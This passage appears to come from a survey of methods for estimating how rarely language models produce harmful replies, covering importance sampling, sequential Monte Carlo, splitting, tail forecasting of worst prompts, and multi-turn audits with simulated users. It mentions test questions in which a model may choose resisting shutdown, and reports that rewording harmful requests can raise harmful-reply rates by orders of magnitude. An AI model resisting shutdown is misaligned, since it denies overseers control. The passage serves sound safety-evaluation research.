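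The score measures how often a request from the first group ranks above one from the second, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The result supports using the method to decide which requests need closer study, but it gives little information about how accurate the estimated rates are.

The importance-sampling baseline was also a simplified version of Angell and colleagues' method. It drew its replies directly from a variant with the refusal behaviour removed, without mixing in the target, switching back to the target after the opening, or searching for the best strength. These steps are meant to control the weights, so a tuned version would probably have done better.

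Extrapolation is not guaranteed to be right on average, because the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours. It can also miss the same failures that importance sampling misses. In the insult example, blending in more of the variant makes X common but leaves Y rare, so the line describes only X and the estimate is again about 1 in a million.

### Copying promising partial replies

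Sequential Monte Carlo keeps many partial replies going at once, copies those that seem likely to become harmful, and drops others. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a "twist" function ψ to judge how promising a partial reply is. The ideal twist is proportional to the probability that the reply will end in the event. When the program adds a token, the partial reply gets the weight

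w = [p(token) / q(token)] × [ψ(after the token) / ψ(before the token)]

At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces the twist in the numerator. The program copies partial replies in proportion to their weights and multiplies the average weight from each step to get the final estimate. The twists cancel over a whole reply, so a poor twist makes the estimate noisier without changing its average.

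The average estimate is below the true value on the logarithmic scale, so a typical run tends to underestimate. Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the average, but it requires one exact draw from the target's harmful replies. For a very rare harm, getting that draw could take as much work as naive sampling.

The test used a small model trained on children's stories, and the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by naive sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The upper and lower bounds eventually came close together when the twist guided only the copying. Using the twist to guide the choice of tokens as well reduced the number of partial replies needed by orders of magnitude. The copying then made no clear difference, because the proposal was already good.

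Later work has mostly used the technique to control what models write. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses it to make bad outputs less likely, and *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses it to produce text that meets specified requirements.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that copies partial replies without training anything or changing any token probabilities. At intervals, the program groups the partial replies by features of the model's internal activations and keeps about the same number in each group. Suppose ten partial replies have a weight of 0.1 each, and one looks likely to become harmful. The program might replace that one with five copies weighted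 0.02 each, and reduce the other nine to five weighted 0.18 each. The weights still add up to 1, and the estimate is the sum of the weights of the replies that turn out harmful.

This estimate is right on average no matter how the program forms the groups. The auditor can also change the definition of harm afterwards and reuse the same replies, whereas a proposal built for one definition may rarely produce replies that count as harmful under another. But every token still comes from the target, so if a harmful reply depends on one very unlikely first word, the program has nothing to copy until the target produces that word. Copying should help most when a reply becomes harmful in stages.

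*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar splitting technique to a model's internal activations, partly because text is made of separate tokens and is hard to adjust gradually.

### Markov chain methods

A Markov chain method starts with one complete reply and keeps revising it. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut the current reply at a random point and let the model write a new ending. The program then accepts or rejects the revision by a rule that favours replies with an extreme score. The program strengthens this preference in ten steps, so the replies gradually move into the rare part of the distribution. A statistical method then combines the replies from all ten steps and corrects for the preference.

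Dorman and colleagues studied a model with 8 million parameters, also trained on children's stories, and estimated how often it writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the Markov chain reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and its estimates in the tail were more precise. Doubling the number of revisions changed some estimates for the rarest text by nearly 100%, so they mainly trust the order of magnitude of those estimates.

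Many of the extreme replies were nonsense, including a name that ended in dozens of repetitions of "ru". The readability formula counts letters per word, so one very long word gets a very high score. A search for extreme scores can easily find flaws in the score instead of the behaviour the auditor was looking for.

The method needs only the model's replies, not its weights, provided that the auditor can have the model continue a partial reply. It also needs a score that rises gradually as a reply gets closer to the event. A judge that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" can't guide the chain until the chain has already reached a harmful reply. Yang and colleagues compared the method with their own and found that this one produced no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to its small revisions, which seldom lead to replies of a very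 different kind.

### Finding bad replies without estimating their rate

Some audits only need examples of harmful replies. In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) imagine an auditor who can send 1,000 queries to a model. Their program varies the temperature to produce replies across a chosen range of probabilities, and a person then reads them. The table gives the number of dangerous answers per 1,000 replies to six yes-or-no questions.

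| Question about | Llama-3-8B, ordinary sampling | Llama-3-8B, scouting | Mistral-7B, ordinary sampling | Mistral-7B, scouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a court summons | 6 | 28 | 0 | 50 |
| Selling all one's Apple shares | 0 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| Using "12345" as a password | 3 | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Putting chemical waste in the bin | 1 | 31 | 0 | 16 |
| Taking an overdose of a painkiller | 17 | 30 | 5 | 64 |
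| Firing a pregnant employee | 0 | 43 | 0 | 43 |

Scouting found more dangerous answers than ordinary sampling in every case. But the program changed the temperature to find them, so only the ordinary samples can be used to estimate how often a model gives such answers. The 43 answers about firing a pregnant employee, for example, do not mean that either model gives such advice 4.3% of the time. For Llama-3-8B and the painkiller question, 17 dangerous answers in 1,000 ordinary samples give an estimated rate of 1.7%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 2.7%.

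Bell and Fonseca also report each reply's probability at the model's normal temperature, adjusted for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On the painkiller question, Mistral-7B's dangerous answers averaged 0.77 on this measure with ordinary sampling and 0.13 with scouting. For a reply of 30 tokens, the longest they allowed, these values correspond to total probabilities of about 4 in 10,000 and 5 × 10⁻²⁷. A user will practically never see a wording as improbable as the second, but might see the same answer worded differently.

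## From single prompts to many prompts

A public chatbot receives a stream of different prompts, so chance enters twice: in which prompt arrives, and in which reply the model draws. Sampling from an altered model deals only with the replies. Write r(x) for the probability that a reply to prompt x is harmful, and D(x) for the share of queries that use that prompt. The risk of a randomly chosen query is then

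average risk = Σ D(x) × r(x), over all prompts x

Very different systems can have the same average risk. Suppose that in one system every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply, while in another, one prompt in a million always gets a harmful reply and the rest never do. The two fail equally often over a stream of unrelated queries, but an auditor who estimates r(x) for 1,000 random prompts would find the risk in the first system at once and have only a 0.1% chance of drawing a dangerous prompt in the second. The second system is also easier to abuse, because anyone who learns a dangerous prompt can get a harmful reply every time.

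At an average risk of one in a million, a million queries produce one harmful reply on average. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. With three million queries, the chance of at least one rises to 95%. A service that answers a billion queries a day would give about 1,000 harmful replies daily. Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one harmful reply by multiplying the risk by the number of queries, which gives 100% for a million queries. The approximation is accurate only when the product is well below one.

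### Rewording a request

To see how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. Grok-3 refused to reword four others, which concerned biosecurity. The versions differed in the way requests naturally do when different people ask for the same thing, and were not designed as attacks. Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the risk for each version. Rewording a request often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude.

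The table shows the estimated risk for one request, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The last two columns show the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply in a separate check of 100 requests, with 100 ordinary samples for each wording.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewrite | 100 requests, original | 100 requests, riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
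| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 5% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 17% | 64% |

The ordinary samples are the stronger evidence, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. But they still compare one wording with the most extreme of 25, so they show how widely the risk varies, not that rewording raises it on average. Some rewrites also ask for less than the originals. One original asks how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, while its rewrite asks only how to confront him physically and avoid detection. It might be reasonable for a model to answer the rewrite more often.

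An audit of a single prompt therefore measures the risk of only one wording, however many samples it draws. Suppose users were equally likely to send the original xenophobia request or any of its 25 rewrites. The riskiest rewrite alone would give Llama-3.1-8B an average risk of at least 0.28 / 26, or about 1%, some 80,000 times the estimate for the original.

The remedy is to sample prompts as well as replies. If an auditor can afford N replies and draws k of them for each prompt, the variance of the estimated average risk is

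variance = (W + k × B) / N

where W is the average variance of the verdicts within a prompt and B is the variance of r(x) between prompts. The variance is lowest when k is 1, so for the average it is best to use a new prompt for every reply. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts get one reply each and none is harmful, the rule of three puts the average risk below 0.003. But one reply per prompt says almost nothing about which prompts are dangerous or how bad the worst of them is.

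### Searching the inputs or extrapolating from activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center use greedy decoding to remove chance from the reply, so a given input either always produces a certain token or never does. They estimate how often random inputs produce that token.

The experiments used small transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as English words or strings of hexadecimal digits, with every token drawn independently. Running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind gave reference probabilities. The tokens chosen for testing had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and there were usually 256 of them for each kind of input and model. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,000 times, which is usually too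 few for naive sampling to find the token even once.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare token and reweight the inputs they find, as in importance sampling over replies. The token-by-token search makes an input token more likely if it tends to raise the rare token's score. It treats each position separately, so it can miss an output that depends on a combination of input tokens, such as two identical tokens at the end. The random-walk search revises a complete input one token at a time and favours changes that raise the score, so it can find such combinations.

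The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations and don't need an input that produces the token. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score. The other takes the activations just before the final scores and splits each into two parts. It pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion combinations, and calculates the share that would produce the token.

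Suppose the token needs an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs in 1 input in 10,000. About 6.6 of the inputs have the first value and about 6.6 have the second, so about 43 combinations, or 1 in 100 million, have both. This estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently, but it doesn't require any single input to have both values, and probably none did.

To score the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio between the true probability T and the estimate E:

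loss = T/E − ln(T/E) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The formula is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who is unsure of the true value minimizes expected loss by reporting their true expected value. The table gives average losses over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
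|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Search beat extrapolation on average, and the random walk had the clearest lead on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But these scores include a correction that would be impossible in a real audit, because it requires the true probabilities of the other tokens. Wu and Hilton fitted a curve to those probabilities and used it to adjust each method's estimates, since several methods often returned zero, and the loss for an estimate of zero is infinite.

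Search can also fail on problems where extrapolation is easy. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash's probability. A language model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger could pose a similar problem for search, though it is less clear that extrapolation would help there.

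This benchmark is very different from a chatbot in use. Both search methods need D(x) to compute their weights. Wu and Hilton know D(x) because they designed the inputs, but nobody knows the probability of each prompt that real users might send. They suggest generating the inputs with another model, which would make D(x) computable, but it is unclear how well that model would imitate users. The benchmark's outputs are also single tokens, and a developer worried about one token could block it.

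### Likelier stages and the cost of an underestimate

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, appeared in July 2026 and uses the same benchmark. Their method splits the rare event into a chain of likelier stages. Let s be the rare token's score minus the highest score among all other tokens, so that the model writes the token when s reaches zero. For a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, … that ends at zero,

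P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × …

The program starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs and sets the first threshold so that about 40% of them pass. It copies the vectors that pass until there are 2,000 again, then shifts each copy at random, rejecting any shift that would put the copy below the threshold. Then it sets the next threshold. If 40% pass each time, the program can estimate a probability of about 1 in 100 million after 20 stages, without having to find anything rare at any one stage.

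The random shifts have to produce activations that real inputs could plausibly cause. Parulekar and Liu judge this with a fitted curve, and the results depend heavily on the curve's tails. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, one estimate was at least 1,000 times too low with the heavy-tailed curve they chose, compared with 11 with a normal curve. Even if the curve fits well, it's possible that no actual text produces the activations at the end of the chain.

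They also replaced the loss. Theirs is finite for an estimate of zero, so the methods need no correction based on the true answers:

loss = T^(α−2) × ∫ (u − T) / (u + ε)^α du, from u = T to u = E

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. With α at 2 and ε at 0, the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's loss. With α at 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low about as much as one that is ten times too high. With α at 2, it penalizes the low estimate nearly five times as much as the high one.

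| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk search | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Token-by-token search | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Recombination | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

The search methods now rank last by a wide margin. For the rarest tokens, they often found no input, so their estimates were zero. This reverses the earlier ranking, mostly because zero estimates are no longer raised to a plausible value. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had worsened recombination's results.

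Which of the two activation methods is better depends on α. Splitting's typical errors are smaller, but some of its estimates are far too low. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. When errors in both directions are weighted equally, splitting does better on two models and about the same on the third. When underestimates are weighted more heavily, recombination does better on all three because of its upward bias. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, while one whose small team couldn't handle the false alarms might not. Auditors should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before comparing methods.

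Some of splitting's lead is uncertain. At a true probability of 1 in a billion, the reference count is about four hits, so its standard error is nearly 50%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at α = 1.5. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

Another of their checks shows that agreement between repeated runs is poor evidence that an estimate is right. They ran the splitting method five times on each of 264 tokens, and the runs agreed closely even where the estimates were badly wrong. Variation between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in the error on a logarithmic scale.

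### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

An auditor might have 1,000 prompts and want to know about the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the larger set from the most dangerous prompts in the smaller one. Their elicitation probability is the r(x) defined above, the chance that a reply to prompt x shows the behaviour in question. They forecast three quantities for n future prompts:

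- the highest elicitation probability among them
- the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold
- the chance of at least one bad reply if each prompt gets one reply

All three depend on how quickly Q(n), the level that only 1 prompt in n reaches, rises as n grows. A sample of 1,000 prompts gives direct estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but not of Q(100,000).

The forecast first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of 0.000001 has a score of −2.6, and a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.4. The score grows without limit as p approaches one, so extending a trend in the scores can't produce a probability above one.

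The next step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of only three types of distribution once it is suitably rescaled. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel. High in a Gumbel tail, the share S of prompts that exceed a score falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

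ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. A share 1/n of prompts exceed Q(n), so setting S to 1/n gives the score at that level, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Reversing the conversion gives the probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The logarithm of Q(n) therefore shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in n. Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the forecast shrinks it by another quarter for 10,000 prompts, to 2.25, and again for 100,000, to about 1.69. These exponents correspond to probabilities of about 0.006 and 0.02. If the value for 1 in 1,000 had been 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.006 instead of 0.02. Such differences can easily arise by chance, because the line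 is fitted to only ten points.

The choice of the Gumbel type is a hypothesis that needs support from tests. Jones and colleagues motivate it by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computation used increases. Drawing more prompts is a crude form of optimisation, so they expect the best of n prompts to improve in a similar way.

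### How the forecasts did

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and used them to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many as in the sample. They tested two Claude models and the versions of those models that had not been trained as assistants.

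Sampling replies to so many prompts would have taken too much computation, so for most tests Jones and colleagues wrote one short sentence answering each question and computed the probability that the model would reply with exactly that sentence. Some tests used only the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. These probabilities are higher, but they apply to an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply.

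A second set of tests, on ordinary use, covered 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as legal or medical assistance. The event was the model choosing a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown, in a two-option question. The table gives average errors in powers of ten. The baseline fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

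| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The tail method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, and some forecasts missed by much more. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts for the worst prompt fell within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts from larger samples were more accurate, with an average error between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten from 1,000 prompts, compared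 with around 2 for most forecasts from 100.

The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since the tail method underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. A straight line will overestimate if the true curve bends downwards further out, as it does when the scores follow a normal distribution.

The fixed sentence is the weakest part of the evidence because it captures only one wording of the harm. The forecasts could still correctly predict how such probabilities grow, but a developer needs to know about the harm in any wording. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, and counted those that contained the key word.

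In that test, the forecast for the worst prompt was off by an average of 0.12 or 0.17 (the paper gives both figures), compared with 0.29 for reusing the highest rate in the sample. In some sets, no prompt was above 50% in the sample, but one was later. The forecast predicted this three times out of four.

This is the most relevant result for an audit, but it has two limitations. Replies were scored with a word list, which can flag refusals. Also, the highest of many sampled rates is too high even when no prompt is unusually risky. If each of 10,000 prompts had a true risk of 1% and was sampled 100 times, the highest count would be about 6 or 7 hits. This bias affects both the original sample and the later prompts, so a forecast can match the observed maximum without matching the true one. Better estimates for each prompt would help, and importance sampling from an altered model might provide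 them.

### New wordings of old requests

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast with their rewrites. They wanted the chance that at least one of n new prompts would have a risk above a level τ. If F(τ) is the share of audited prompts with a risk of τ or less, and the new prompts come independently from the same distribution, then

P(at least one above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1 audited prompt in 2,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does so is 39%. When F was estimated from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, the forecasts closely matched the results on the other 70%.

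This forecast uses the observed distribution without fitting a tail. If no audited prompt exceeds τ, F(τ) is one and the forecast is zero, however many new prompts arrive. The forecast can therefore estimate how often known levels of risk will recur, but it cannot predict a prompt worse than any in the sample. The method of Jones and colleagues is designed to predict such prompts.

The split also made the test easier than it looks. Angell and colleagues describe dividing individual rewrites at random and mention no step to keep the rewrites of one request together. The chance that all 25 versions of a request would land on the same side is about 1 in 7,000, so almost every request would have had versions in both the audited part and the "unseen" part. The match shows that the method can forecast new wordings of requests it already covers. Testing it on new requests would require keeping all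 versions of each request on the same side, and the fit would probably be worse, since there are only 309 requests.

### What a forecast has to assume

Both forecasts require future prompts to come from the same distribution as the sample, but that distribution can change as people find new uses for a model and attackers revise prompts that fail. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such shifts, but reply that developers can draw the sample from past use or a small release and update the forecast as new prompts arrive. This is a good answer for ordinary use, which changes gradually, but a weak one for attacks because they can spread within hours.

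The effect of one kind of shift is easy to calculate. If an attack becomes popular and makes the most dangerous prompts ten times as common, the worst of 100,000 prompts will be as bad as the forecast for a million. In the example above, that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.05. A new kind of attack that never appeared in the sample could raise it far more. Wu and Hilton suggest auditing a deliberately broad distribution that gives at least some probability to anything a user might send. But dangerous inputs then become much rarer in the audit than in use, so the auditor has to estimate much smaller probabilities.

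Queries are not independent when people copy prompts from each other. In the system where one prompt in a million always gets a harmful reply, suppose each prompt circulates until 1,000 people have sent it. A million queries then contain only 1,000 different prompts. The chance of any harmful reply falls from 63% to 0.1%, but if one occurs, 1,000 do. The expected number is still one, because expected values add whether or not the queries are independent. An auditor can therefore report the expected number of failures without assuming independence, but should count different prompts rather than queries when forecasting the worst failure.

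The hardest assumption to defend is that the sample already represents the tail. Suppose 1 prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts and the fitted line gives no sign of the trick. Yet 100,000 new prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one that uses it.

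One response is to search for such prompts directly, by optimising prompts or training the model to reveal the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that this search can find prompts too rare to matter and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. But it makes different assumptions from a forecast, so the two methods can complement each other. Jones and colleagues also propose checking how well the tail fits and adding margins of error, which their published forecasts lack.

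Forecasts become less reliable the further they extrapolate. Jones and colleagues argue that moving from their tests to billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from a sample of 1,000 to a billion queries spans six powers of ten, more than twice as far as any forecast they checked for the worst prompt. When they used the method to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, they found that it tended to overestimate, and more so in longer forecasts.

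## Conversations in which a user also speaks

The forecasts described so far treat each query as one prompt with one reply. In a longer conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, along with the user's response. The chatbot's probabilities cover only its own turns, so an auditor also needs a model of the user to estimate how likely a conversation is to reach a topic. The estimate then applies to that chatbot with that kind of user. The same chatbot might discuss overdoses in 1 conversation in 100 with one kind of user and in 1 in 10,000 with another.

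### The multi-turn formula

The chain rule works for conversations too. Write c for the user's turns and x for the model's replies. If D gives the probability of the opening prompt and u gives the probabilities of the user's later turns, then

P(conversation) = D(c₁) × p(x₁ | c₁) × u(c₂ | c₁, x₁) × p(x₂ | c₁, x₁, c₂) × …

Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to this case. The auditor draws the opening prompt from data, the replies from an altered model q, and the user's later turns from a simulator. The estimate is an average over many such conversations:

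P(harm) = average of h × Πₜ [p(xₜ | all earlier turns) / q(xₜ | all earlier turns)]

Here h is 1 if the judge finds the conversation harmful and 0 otherwise. The user's probabilities do not appear, because they are the same in both distributions and cancel. The auditor therefore only has to sample the user's turns, not know their probabilities. In principle volunteers could act as the user, although they would be talking to a model altered to be unsafe.

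Angell and colleagues list the formula under future work, and all their experiments use single prompts. The weights are likely to be the main difficulty in practice, because they multiply from turn to turn. Suppose the logarithm of each turn's weight is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other turns. The variance of the total weight, relative to its squared mean, is then 1.7 after one turn and about 22,000 after ten. An auditor could limit this growth by using the altered model for only one or two turns. The formula also doesn't make unusual user messages more common, so if harm depends on one, the simulator has to produce it by chance.

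### Which topic comes first

Suppose each turn of a conversation has a 2% chance of reaching topic A and a 3% chance of reaching topic B, whatever came before. As with tokens, the auditor can ask which comes first. Turns that reach neither topic don't affect the answer, so the probability that A comes first is a / (a + b), where a and b are the chances per turn of reaching A and B. Here that is 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4. The table gives this probability when one or both chances are halved.

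| Chance per turn of A and B | A first, no limit on length | A first within 20 turns | B first within 20 turns | Neither after 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Halving the chances of both topics doesn't change the probability that A comes up first, because the common factor cancels. An order query can therefore be accurate even when the overall rate is wrong. For example, if simulated users change the subject half as often as real people, both topics take longer to come up, but A still comes first 40% of the time.

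Errors in the relative rate do not cancel. Suppose A is a dangerous dose of a medicine and B is advice to see a doctor. The model tends to give B once the user has described other symptoms. If simulated users describe their symptoms twice as often as real users do, they might double the chance of B without changing the chance of A. The probability that A comes first would then fall from 0.40 to 0.25. A judge that misses a larger share of one topic than of the other would distort the result in the same way.

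Real conversations can also end before either topic comes up. If each turn has a 10% chance of ending the conversation this way, A comes first in 13% of all conversations. Halving each topic's chance of coming up on a given turn lowers this to 8%, but A's share of the conversations that reach either topic stays at 40%.

The cancellation also requires the ratio of A's chance to B's to stay the same throughout the conversation. Suppose B has a 3% chance at every turn, while A cannot occur in the first ten turns and has a 4% chance at each turn after that. A then comes first with probability 0.42, but halving all the chances raises this to 0.49, because more conversations get past the tenth turn without reaching B. Chances probably often change during a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe through a combination of turns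 that are each acceptable alone.

### Who takes the user's part

The simplest way to generate the user's turns is with the audited model itself. A chat model reads a conversation as a single text in which markers show who is speaking, so it can continue the user's turns as well as its own. Every probability then comes from one network, and an auditor can run token-level queries across several turns. But training a model to be an assistant may make it worse at imitating users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) reports a preliminary experiment on writing tasks in which a small Qwen model behaved more like real users before that training than after it.

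The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the new model, describes how well the company's models imitate users. Each model expanded summaries of what real users had written in coding sessions into full messages, then tried to tell the real sessions from the imitations. More capable models were better at telling them apart, and this ability was improving faster than the ability to write realistic messages. Because the summaries specified what to ask for, the test covers how a user's turn is worded but not what the user chooses to bring up, which also affects an audit.

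A separate model gives the auditor more control because it can play users with different goals and temperaments. Developers have also trained models specifically to write like users.

An auditor can use real people's messages by showing the model a recorded conversation up to some point and sampling its next reply, as OpenAI has done. But if the new reply differs from the recorded one, the person's next message may no longer make sense. This method can therefore measure the chance of reaching a topic at one turn, after a history that another model helped to write, but it cannot follow the new conversation any further. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark for simulated users, similarly criticizes tests that score single replies to fixed histories.

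With scripted questions, the auditor knows exactly which conversations the test covers. The questions can come from a network that links those with similar meanings. A random walk starts at one question and moves to a linked one at each turn. Few real users would follow such a path, and in a simple random walk the next question doesn't depend on the model's replies.

### Conversations between two copies of Claude

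Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models (May 2025) describes conversations that drifted to a topic nobody requested. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most of the conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, about 96 times on average.

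The rate depended heavily on the setting. Anthropic also ran automated audits in which the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of these reached the same spiritual state within 50 turns. Assuming a constant chance per turn, that chance is about 0.3%. It would have to be at least 2.3%, about eight times as high, for at least half of the conversations to reach the state within 30 turns.

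The chance was not constant, however, since the spiritual phase usually followed a philosophical one. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase began. An audit that stopped at turn seven or sampled only single replies would have missed most of the drift.

The 2026 system card reports later measurements, again from 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in under 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended spiritually 32% of the time, while none did for any model from the 4.5 generation onwards. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 200 conversations is still consistent with a rate of up to 1.5% for each of these models.

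These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the instructions and the definitions of the event were different. A conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it. Newer models also drifted, but to other topics. 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of the conversation's failure to end.

### How closely simulated users match real ones

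Two copies of an assistant are an extreme case, since neither is simulating a person. Mehri and colleagues tested 24 models that were simulating human users. They took 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had a language model extract the user's goal from each. A simulated user then pursued the same goal with the same assistant each time. Another model described how each real and simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared each group's share of the real and the simulated conversations.

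The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. The first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| User | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
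| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Even the best simulators were much further from real users than real users were from each other. UserLM-8b did best on writing, but its result may be inflated because it was trained on WildChat. The simulators imitated requests and background information fairly well, but their style and conversational responses were less realistic. Combining two simulators with different habits gave a closer match than either alone. When the researchers compared the raw text instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, so an auditor should not rely on simulated conversations just because they read like real ones.

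*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, using the same AI agent for both. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start, and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than with real people. On an overall score for similarity to people, the best simulator reached 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

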